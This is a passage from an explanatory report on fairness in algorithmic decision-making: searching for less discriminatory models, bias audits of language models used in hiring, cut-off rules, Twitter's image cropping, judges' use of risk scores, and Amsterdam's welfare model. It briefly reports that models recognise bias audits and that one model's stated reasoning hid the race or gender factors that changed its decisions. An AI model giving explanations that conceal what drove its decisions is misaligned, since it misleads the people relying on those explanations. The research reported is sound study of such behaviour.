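Model multiplicity means that many models can have about equal accuracy but treat individuals or groups differently. Builders who train one model and stop have in effect picked one of these at random. They could instead search for a less discriminatory algorithm, which US discrimination law gives them a reason to do. A basic search has five steps:

1. Decide how much accuracy the organization can give up, before looking at any disparities.
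2. Train many candidates, varying the seed, the sample of training records, the inputs or the settings.
3. Discard candidates whose accuracy falls outside the tolerance.
4. Compare the disparities of the rest on records that none of them used in training, and choose the smallest.
5. Measure the chosen model again on a third set of records.

Suppose a lender trains four models and will accept any whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best. It compares them on 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and later compares them again on new applicants.

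| Model | Accuracy | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap | Gap among new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 50% | 35% | 15 points | 14 points |
| 2 | 84.6% | 48% | 40% | 8 points | 11 points |
| 3 | 84.3% | 47% | 38% | 9 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 82.0% | 44% | 42% | 2 points | 3 points |

The lender rules out model 4 and chooses model 2, which nearly halves the gap and makes four more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than model 1. But among new applicants, model 2's gap is 11 points, not 8. The smallest of several measured gaps is often small partly by luck, so the lender needs the third set of records. With 500 applicants per group, each measured gap has a standard error of about three points, so the lender could not reliably tell from the first comparison whether model 2 or model 3 had the smaller gap.

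Multiplicity also raises a problem for individuals. Models 1 and 2 are almost equally accurate, but each would approve some people the other would reject. A rejected applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used one and not the other. Choosing the model with the smaller gap between groups is easier to justify than choosing at random, but it doesn't make the individual decisions more certain.

### The limits of a search

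*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that accuracy and disparity on existing records aren't enough to identify a better model. Suppose a lender has one set of records showing who repaid and another listing later applicants. A rule that approved only the people who repaid in the first set and everyone in the second would have perfect accuracy on the first and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for anyone else. Candidate models therefore need testing on new records. If none are left, Laufer and colleagues say people must judge whether a model can reasonably be expected to work in future, partly by how complex it is.

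They also calculated when equal selection rates are impossible without some loss. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the weight given to false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, equal selection rates need not reduce usefulness as long as the current model scores no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (p₁ − p₂).

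Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, p₁ and p₂ their base rates, and n₊ and n₋ the numbers of people with and without the outcome.

If two groups of 1,000 have base rates of 50% and 20%, a perfect model selects 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. When λ is 1, the way to equalize these numbers that loses the least utility is to select another 300 people from the second group, all of them wrongly. The true positive rate stays at 100%, and the false positive rate rises to 300 in 1,300, or 23%, which gives a U* of 0.77. For any model that scores below 0.77, another could in principle exist that is at least as useful and has equal selection rates.

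Real models can be far below the threshold U*. With ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, U* is 0.91, while COMPAS scores about 0.30. But the calculation assumes that the alternative model can use everyone's true outcome. Base rates alone therefore don't support a court's claim that equal selection rates must make its predictions worse, though a critic can't assume that the court's data would produce a better model.

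Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. But with full information about the population, an efficient method can get as close to that model as anyone wants. The more serious obstacle in practice is that builders have data on only a sample of the population.

Their own experiments tested a crude search on samples. They trained up to 100 models of the same type, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and checked it on another. On census income data, the chosen model's gap was between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points smaller than the candidates' average. Changing only the seed of a random forest gave the smallest improvement, though usefulness rose slightly. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by 1.7 points but usefulness fell by 1.9. On a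 smaller German credit dataset, where the initial gap was already tiny, no search reduced it significantly.

The searches also often missed the best candidate. When only the random forest's seed varied, the model with the smallest gap on the first set also had the smallest gap on the second 30% of the time. A builder acting in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

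### When to stop looking

The next model trained might always be better, so builders need a rule for when to stop searching. Hays and colleagues start from two amounts that the builders have to set: the cost of training one more model and the value of reducing the disparity. If a model costs $10 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction at $100, another model is worth training only if the expected reduction is more than 0.1 points.

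The expected reduction equals the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. Nobody knows either figure, but both have upper limits. A gap can't fall below zero, so the improvement can't exceed the current smallest gap. After t models, where t is at least 2, the chance of beating the best is at most

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

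where δ is the accepted risk that this limit fails at some point in the search. The builders stop when p times the smallest gap so far falls below their threshold. The table uses a δ of 5% and a smallest gap of 8 points.

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next one is better | Highest expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 3.3 points |
| 61 | 11% | 0.9 points |
| 101 | 7.3% | 0.6 points |
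| 1,001 | 1.0% | 0.08 points |

After 101 models, the next one has on average only about a 1% chance of setting a new record. The limit is higher because the rule must also protect against stopping too early in searches that have been unlucky so far. If the smallest gap stayed at 8 points, the firm with a threshold of 0.1 would train about 770 models.

That is probably more models than it needs. In Hays and colleagues' experiments, each extra model after about the sixtieth reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. They estimate that their models cost about $0.00004 each to train, so a few hundred unnecessary ones add little expense. For a large model that takes days to train, the same rule could be very expensive.

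The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one randomized training process, so a hospital can't use it to learn that it should have predicted illness instead of spending. It also assumes that luck distorts the measured gap at least as much for later record-holders as for earlier ones. Hays and colleagues trained on samples of only 3,000 records, whereas a lender may have millions. They expect models trained on more data to differ less from each other, so a lender might gain less from retraining than these experiments suggest.

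### How much choice there is

The Rashomon set is the collection of models whose accuracy is within a given tolerance of the best model's. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, studied the largest possible Rashomon set, which includes every way of making a yes-or-no decision about each person that stays within the tolerance.

A small example shows why this set grows so quickly. Suppose a model decides about 100 people, and reversing any one decision lowers accuracy by the same amount. If the tolerance allows one reversal, there are 101 possible combinations of decisions, including the original. With up to two reversals there are 5,051, and with up to three there are 166,751, about 97% of which have exactly three reversals. Dai and colleagues prove the same pattern for large datasets and small tolerances, where the average model in the set loses as much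 accuracy as the tolerance allows.

Dai and colleagues also found that searching the set deliberately leads to much fairer models than choosing from it at random. If each group in the example has 50 people, approving three more people from B raises its selection rate by 6 percentage points. Three random reversals would be spread over both groups, and some would turn approvals into rejections. They therefore advise companies to allow the largest loss of accuracy they can accept, and to expect the chosen model to lose that full amount.

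This large set overstates the choice builders have. It includes arbitrary combinations of decisions that no ordinary training method would produce, and the researchers compare them with an ideal model that uses each person's true probability of the outcome. Under these conditions, they can find the fairest model efficiently, although the general problem is NP-hard. Their results are better evidence that builders should deliberately search for fairer models than of how much improvement they will find.

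### Must fairness cost accuracy?

Some argue that reducing disparities must make a model less accurate. If a model is already the most accurate one possible, changing its decisions can only lower its accuracy or leave it the same. Others point out that real models are seldom the most accurate possible. Hays and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, who observed negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in machine learning for public policy. They also cite skeptics who doubt that retraining can reduce disparities meaningfully.

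Both sides can be right about different systems. An accidental disparity, such as one that depends on the random seed, can often be reduced with almost no loss of accuracy. In most of Hays and colleagues' experiments, choosing the model with the smallest disparity reduced accuracy only slightly. The main exception was random forests trained on mortgage data, where this choice might have reduced accuracy by about 5%.

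Reducing a disparity lowers accuracy when the disparity comes from the information in the inputs. In the earlier hiring example, the group-aware model had already made the best use of the test, so retraining it with new random seeds would not reduce the gap. Only a better test could do so without lowering the employer's standard.

When base rates differ between groups, equalizing selection rates would make even a perfect predictor less accurate, while equalizing error rates would not. For imperfect models, the loss from equalizing error rates depends on how the system uses its scores, and in the tax simulations some constraints of this kind removed most of the revenue.

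Finally, an apparent loss of accuracy may come from faulty labels. In the four-model example, the lender rejected model 4 because it made 30 more mistakes than model 1 on the 1,000 test applicants. Suppose 30 people in group B whom model 4 approved and model 1 rejected had repaid, but the records listed them as defaulters. With correct labels, model 4 would have an accuracy of 85% and model 1 only 82%. The lender, by applying its tolerance to the faulty labels, would have rejected the more accurate and less discriminatory of the two models.

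## Using general language models to judge people

An employer can also skip training a model and ask a general language model, the kind behind chatbots, to judge applicants. The employer gives it a job description, a résumé and a prompt such as "decide whether to advance this candidate to a phone screen". The prompt replaces the target variable but rarely defines a good candidate precisely, so the answer depends heavily on what the model learned earlier.

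A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and that text links names, colleges and dialects to jobs. In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Further training then shifts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The people comparing answers typically judge whether an answer is helpful and safe, not who would do well in a job.

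Using a general language model avoids copying one firm's biased ratings. But an employer can start using the model without collecting any data on outcomes, and then has nothing to check the model's judgments against.

### Choosing the form of the answer

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how the form of the question affects the answer. They created a résumé for each of 14 jobs in India and made further versions by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four models judged them: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B.

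Scores from 0 to 100 reflected large changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did. For one software job, removing three required qualifications from the résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted every version when asked for a yes or no. An employer that switches models has to set a new cut-off score, because the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73.

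Direct comparisons depended on the order of the résumés. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found the opposite tendency in other models, which ranked candidates slightly higher when listed first. An employer that submits applicants in alphabetical order could therefore disadvantage people because of their surnames, much as the Toronto school boards did. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal the problem.

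Employers can also choose the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so Roy and colleagues asked for each judgment 20 times. An employer that asks only once can't tell whether two applicants' scores differ because of the applicants themselves or by chance.

### Audits that change only the name

Tests of these models usually copy field experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. The models received basic details of real US job postings and answered yes or no to offering the applicant a phone screen. A separate test compared male and female names. The table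 shows differences in percentage points, and positive figures mean the models favored White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored White names by about as much as human recruiters had (2.1 points) in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template. Every later model either showed no clear racial gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest gender gap was 5.80 points in favor of women, in Claude 3 Haiku.

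Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in preference training reversed the gap. They didn't test this, and a single model from 2023 can't establish a trend across the industry.

The average gap also does not show how often the name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two profiles in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The published gap implies that about 2,180 of these favored the Black name and 1,460 the White name. If the two numbers had been equal, the gap would have been zero, but the name would still have changed the decision in 15% of pairs.

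Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer systems: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care, using 12 base profiles in each field. None of 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates of Black and White applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the true difference could easily be zero. A larger follow-up ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 places in hiring rankings of four people. The lending and medical rankings were less precise, so they could have missed larger penalties.

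Models can often detect tests. When four applications differed only in the name, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked the purpose of such requests, they described them as tests of bias or fairness 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equally when only a hobby differed, so a tie doesn't show whether a model would favor one group in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings that mixed strong and weak applications, which the models described as tests only 2% of the time.

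### Higher salaries for men

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference, in favor of men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models all gave men higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899 a year.

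The men's and women's résumés differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name line, which contained the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while the male name line clearly did so in only four.

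These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because choosing whom to call and estimating a salary are different tasks. A model asked to estimate a salary may be predicting what the person would earn in today's labor market, where men earn more, instead of what the employer should offer. An audit of callbacks alone would miss this problem.

### How realistic context changes the results

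Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that instructions against bias nearly eliminated racial and gender gaps in interview recommendations when the prompt contained little else. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When given Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White applicants with the same résumé. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female applicants.

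Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. One possible reason is that a stricter standard puts more people near the cut-off. For example, if a name adds 2 points to an applicant's score, it changes the decision only for people who would otherwise fall less than 2 points short. If the share of applicants in that range rises from 1% to 8%, the gap grows from 1 to 8 percentage points.

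This can't be the whole explanation, because company details had an effect even without the stricter standard. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. The researchers found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter reading these explanations would see only plausible reasons based on qualifications.

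*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a signal inside several models that changes hiring rates when researchers strengthen or weaken it. The signal differed by race and gender even when the hiring decisions did not show a gap. These hidden differences could help explain why a small change to a prompt can expose a bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, so their results don't show how newer models would respond to the context that Karvonen and Marks added.

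### Dialect and reward models

Dialect, like a name, can be a clue to someone's background. In a 2024 experiment by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. Keita and colleagues note that fairness instructions in that study hid the bias only superficially.

Most evidence on later models is about how accurately they process African American English, not how they judge its speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, solved reasoning problems less accurately in this dialect than in standard American English. In one comparison of nine smaller models, switching to the dialect lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, more than random typing errors did. Lower accuracy could put applicants who use the dialect at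 a disadvantage in a written or spoken interview, but these results don't show whether newer models still associate the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

Reward models are one possible source of dialect bias, because they determine which answers preference training encourages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs of answers. After software translated the texts into African American English, the models matched the original preferences about 4 percentage points less often on average. They also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals.

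The second finding may partly reflect awkward translation. Dialect speakers had earlier rated one translation tool's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, some reward models scored mainstream English higher and slightly more scored African American English higher. Elle found similarly inconsistent results in ten reward models, whose small preferences for one dialect or the other changed with the type of problem. Reward models therefore handle African American English less reliably, but the evidence doesn't show that they consistently penalize it. Neither study traced these scores to decisions about people.

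### Instructions, redaction and internal edits

Anti-bias instructions are easy to write, but the context experiments show that they can fail when an employer adds ordinary details about the job. Employers therefore need to test the full prompt they intend to use.

Removing names from résumés leaves other clues to race and gender. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favored people associated with Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those associated with Georgetown and Emory. In the salary experiment, the name line accounted for a third to three fifths of the gender gap in the cases where it had a clear effect. The rest came from the wording and would have remained if the name line had been removed.

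Karvonen and Marks also edited the models' internal calculations. At each step, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for Black and White applicants, and for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair of groups differed. They then moved every applicant to the midpoint along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u,

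where v is the original activation, u is the direction (with length 1), v · u is the applicant's position along it, and b is the midpoint. If Black applicants average 3 and White applicants average −1 on this scale, the edit sets everyone to 1 and leaves other directions unchanged.

In four open models, this edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every test and usually to under 1. It also worked when an applicant's college was the only hint of race, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit was the most reliable of the three remedies in these experiments, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't normally give customers. The researchers tested it only on gaps between Black and White applicants and between men and women.

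Another approach is to ask the language model about specific qualifications instead of overall suitability. In the university admissions study by Isley and colleagues, models that used only such criteria showed almost no gender bias. But this works only if the language model reads the criteria correctly. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications, the models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing ones.

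### When treating everyone the same is a mistake

A model that always ignores group differences will also make errors. US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. A model that treats the two alike gives the employer bad advice.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models can recognize such cases. In half of them, the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it doesn't. Difference awareness is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is

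A / (A + W),

where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model distinguishes between groups when it shouldn't. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions of the first kind right and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 of 1,000 of the second kind, it scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness.

GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on either new measure. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Anti-bias instructions nearly always lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was after being given such an instruction.

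In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking models to decide whether a group difference mattered before answering the question gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But a model can raise that score by distinguishing between groups more often, so contextual awareness matters too.

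Some of the questions also depend on contested values. In one, the answer treated as correct is to make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, but people who oppose affirmative action would choose a different answer. An employer therefore has to decide which differences should count and state them in the prompt, because a general request to be unbiased leaves that decision to the model.

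### What name tests reveal about real selection rates

A test that changes only the applicant's name can show that the name affected a model's answers for the résumés and prompt tested. Real applicants differ in more than their names, so researchers can't use the test to determine how many people from each group an employer will select.

Suppose a model ignores names but advances 50% of applicants with continuous work histories and 20% of those with career breaks. If 80% of the men and 60% of the women have continuous histories, the model advances 44% of men and 38% of women, although a test that changed only the applicants' names would show no gap. If the model also raised women's selection rate by 3 percentage points because of their names, the same test would show a bias in favor of women, but the model would still advance a larger share of men (44% versus 41%).

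Names are also an imperfect signal of race, since they suggest social class too, and many real names are less distinctive than those researchers choose. An employer can learn its actual selection rates only by recording which of its own applicants the system advances, using the same model, prompt and cut-off as in its real decisions.

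## Setting cut-offs and giving scores to human decision-makers

An organization can select everyone whose model score is above a cut-off, always select the highest scorer, or show the scores to a person who decides. The same scores can produce different disparities in each case.

### Moving a single cut-off

Here are the invented scores of 1,000 job applicants from each of two groups.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
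|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 60 to 79 | 250 | 150 |
| 40 to 59 | 350 | 320 |
| 20 to 39 | 200 | 300 |
| 0 to 19 | 100 | 200 |

An employer selects everyone who reaches the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's selection rate divided by A's | B's rejection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 3% | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| 60 | 35% | 18% | 0.51 | 1.26 |
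| 40 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 2.00 |

Lowering the cut-off narrows the ratio between the groups' selection rates but widens the ratio between their rejection rates. At a cut-off of 20, applicants from B are nearly as likely as those from A to be selected, but twice as likely to be rejected. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's figure for the disparity unless the vendor measured it at the cut-off the employer will use.

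### Separate cut-offs for each group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to reach equalized odds by changing only the cut-offs, without retraining the model. Their method works as follows:

1. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible cut-off. Plotted against each other, these form the group's ROC curve.
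2. Look for a pair of rates that every group can reach. The curves may not cross anywhere useful, so a single cut-off per group is often not enough.
3. Where a group's curve is too good, use two cut-offs for that group and decide at random about the people who score between them.
4. Of all the pairs within reach, choose the one whose mistakes cost least.

Suppose a lender's score predicts repayment better for group A than for group B.

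| Group and cut-off | Approved among people who would repay | Approved among people who would default |
|---|---|---|
| A, 80 | 60% | 10% |
| A, 60 | 80% | 20% |
| A, 40 | 90% | 50% |
| B, 60 | 75% | 30% |

To match B's rates, the lender approves everyone in A who scores at least 80, rejects everyone below 40 and tosses a coin for the rest. This approves 75% of A's good borrowers (halfway between 60% and 90%) and 30% of its defaulters (halfway between 10% and 50%). If A has 500 of each, the lender makes 375 good loans and 150 bad ones, compared with 400 and 100 at a cut-off of 60, and nobody in B benefits from the change.

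Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it can be met without randomizing decisions. A cut-off slightly above 60 would approve 75% of A's good borrowers and fewer than 20% of its defaulters.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White borrowers in the United States. They imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default.

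| Rule | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

These figures illustrate the method and don't forecast a real lender's losses. The researchers counted a default on any of a person's debts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

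Hardt and colleagues defend the cost of equalized odds on the grounds that it falls on the lender, which can reduce it by finding information that predicts better for the worst-served group. A lender that uses one cut-off for everyone has little reason to look for that information. But the burden doesn't fall only on the lender, because in the credit data equalized odds made it slightly harder for good borrowers in every group to get a loan. Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

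The coin toss is hard to defend to the people it affects. In the example, two applicants from A with a score of 70 can get opposite answers, and an applicant with 45 has the same chance as one with 75. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) adds that people in one group cannot get the odds offered to the other. An applicant from B with a score of 70 is certain of approval, while one from A with the same score is not.

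Separate cut-offs also require the organization to use the protected attribute in each decision, which in the United States risks a claim of disparate treatment. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has explicitly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on hiring tests based on race or sex.

Whether the adjustment corrects a fault or creates a preference can depend on facts that the statistics don't contain. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, the most accurate score draws on something like the language spoken at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score is the applicant's income, which directly affects repayment. The score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test based on those three alone can tell the cases apart.

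### Always taking the highest score

Suppose a model gives the two faces in a photograph scores of 0.51 and 0.49. A system that always picks the higher score would show the first face every time, while one that picks at random in proportion to the scores would show it 51% of the time.

The effect of a gap between two groups' average scores depends on how much scores vary within each group. If group A averages 0.51 and group B 0.49, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a random person from A outscores a random person from B 56% of the time. With the same averages but a standard deviation of only 0.01, the figure is 92%.

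Twitter used a system of this kind to crop photographs for previews. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted where people would look first, and the software centered the crop on the highest-scoring point. In autumn 2020, users posted examples of crops that favored White people over Black people and men over women.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested these complaints for the company. They placed random photographs of celebrities from two groups side by side and recorded which person the model chose, repeating this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results as differences from an even split, which correspond to these shares:

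| Comparison | Share of pairs in which the model chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White and Black women | 57% |
| White and Black men | 52% |

The users were right about race, but the model favored women, not men. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* had reported that the company's previous tests, with 200 trials per comparison, showed no bias. A test of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so it could easily fail to detect a 54% share.

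The cause is uncertain. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of side by side, the preference for White men over Black men reversed. They suspect that the model favors high contrast, and many of the photographs had dark backgrounds.

The 54% share is an average over many pairs. For any one photograph, the model picks the same person every time, and everyone who sees a popular post sees the same crop. Yee and colleagues argue that this amplifies small differences in scores, though they didn't measure by how much. They suggest picking at random among the high-scoring points or letting users choose.

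Twitter chose to rely less on the model. In March 2021 it began testing full-size previews of photographs with standard proportions, and then introduced them for all users of its phone apps. The company concluded that people are better placed than an algorithm to decide how to crop a picture. Equal rates would still have left users with no say in how they appeared.

### Judges with risk scores

*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that when people make the final decisions, a score can satisfy a fairness criterion while the decisions violate it, unless they follow the score strictly.

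Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what judges did when Virginia introduced risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s. A low score brought a recommendation to keep the defendant out of jail or prison. The score left out race but included employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier incarcerations added nine.

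Judges paid attention to the scores. Defendants just below the cut-off for low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to avoid incarceration.

To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared sentences before and after the change for defendants who were and were not eligible for a score. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders didn't change, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. They also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

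| Change in the chance of incarceration | What happened | Simulated, with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants under 23, relative to older ones | +4 points | +15 points |
| Black defendants, relative to White ones | No clear change | +3.7 points |

Judges used their discretion to show leniency to defendants under 23 more often than to older defendants with the same risk score and recommended sentence, by 6 to 7 percentage points. They probably weren't misjudging risk, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

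Among people with high scores, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to use their discretion to spare a Black defendant than a White one with the same score and recommended sentence. In the half of courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for White defendants. The simulated effect on racial disparities is less certain than the effect on young people, because it shrinks if low-risk defendants get short jail terms instead of none. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

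### Does a human in the loop correct bias?

Organizations often respond to concerns about a biased score by saying that a person makes the final decision. This narrows the relative disparity between groups only if the reviewer corrects a larger share of the mistakes in the group with more of them. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 people in group A and 100 in group B, and a reviewer clears 40% of them in each group. That leaves 30 in A and 60 in B, so B still has twice as many. To reach 30 in both groups, the reviewer would have to clear 70% of the people wrongly flagged in B.

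People sometimes correct an algorithm's bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a study of staff in Pennsylvania who used an algorithm to help screen calls about child neglect. The staff reduced the algorithm's disparity between Black and White children by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the algorithm's limitations. Doctors who used the hospital score, by contrast, corrected very little of its bias.

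In other cases, discretion adds a disparity. Albright (2023) found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and White defendants with identical risk scores, partly because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more than others. RAND (2024) found that racial disparities in pretrial detention were smaller where judges followed recommendations more often. Virginia's most responsive courts showed the opposite pattern, so telling judges to comply more will not have the same effect everywhere.

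Laboratory experiments have directly tested whether people use advice differently depending on race. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, which *Man and machine* (2026) reviews, participants predicted defendants' behavior with or without an algorithm's advice. The advice made participants more accurate, but they remained less accurate than the algorithm. It also lowered false positive rates for both Black and White defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

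*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) replicated Green and Chen's finding of racially biased responses on one of their measures when it presented advice the same way they did. The bias did not appear with a system that learned when to offer advice. The algorithm's predictions had a larger racial disparity than those of any group of participants, even though only the participants were shown each defendant's race.

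Evidence from real courts is more limited. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment that gave judges a pretrial risk score. It found no apparent change in how judges treated different races, but a wider gap between men and women, to the disadvantage of men. *Man and machine* also cites a review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racial or ethnic disparities from such advice, but few good studies.

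People who use scores can err in two directions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) distinguishes automation bias, or following a system too readily, from algorithm aversion, or ignoring it even when it is more accurate. Training staff to distrust a score may reduce automation bias but cause algorithm aversion. An organization that relies on human review therefore needs to record the score, the recommendation and the final decision, and compare overrides across groups.

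### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took unusual care over both its welfare-fraud model and its human reviewers. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, after scandals over other Dutch fraud algorithms, the city began designing the model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

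Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

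The model used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postal codes. They chose a model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Their fairness criterion was that different groups should face wrongful investigation at similar rates.

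A council representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 the council called the algorithm disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

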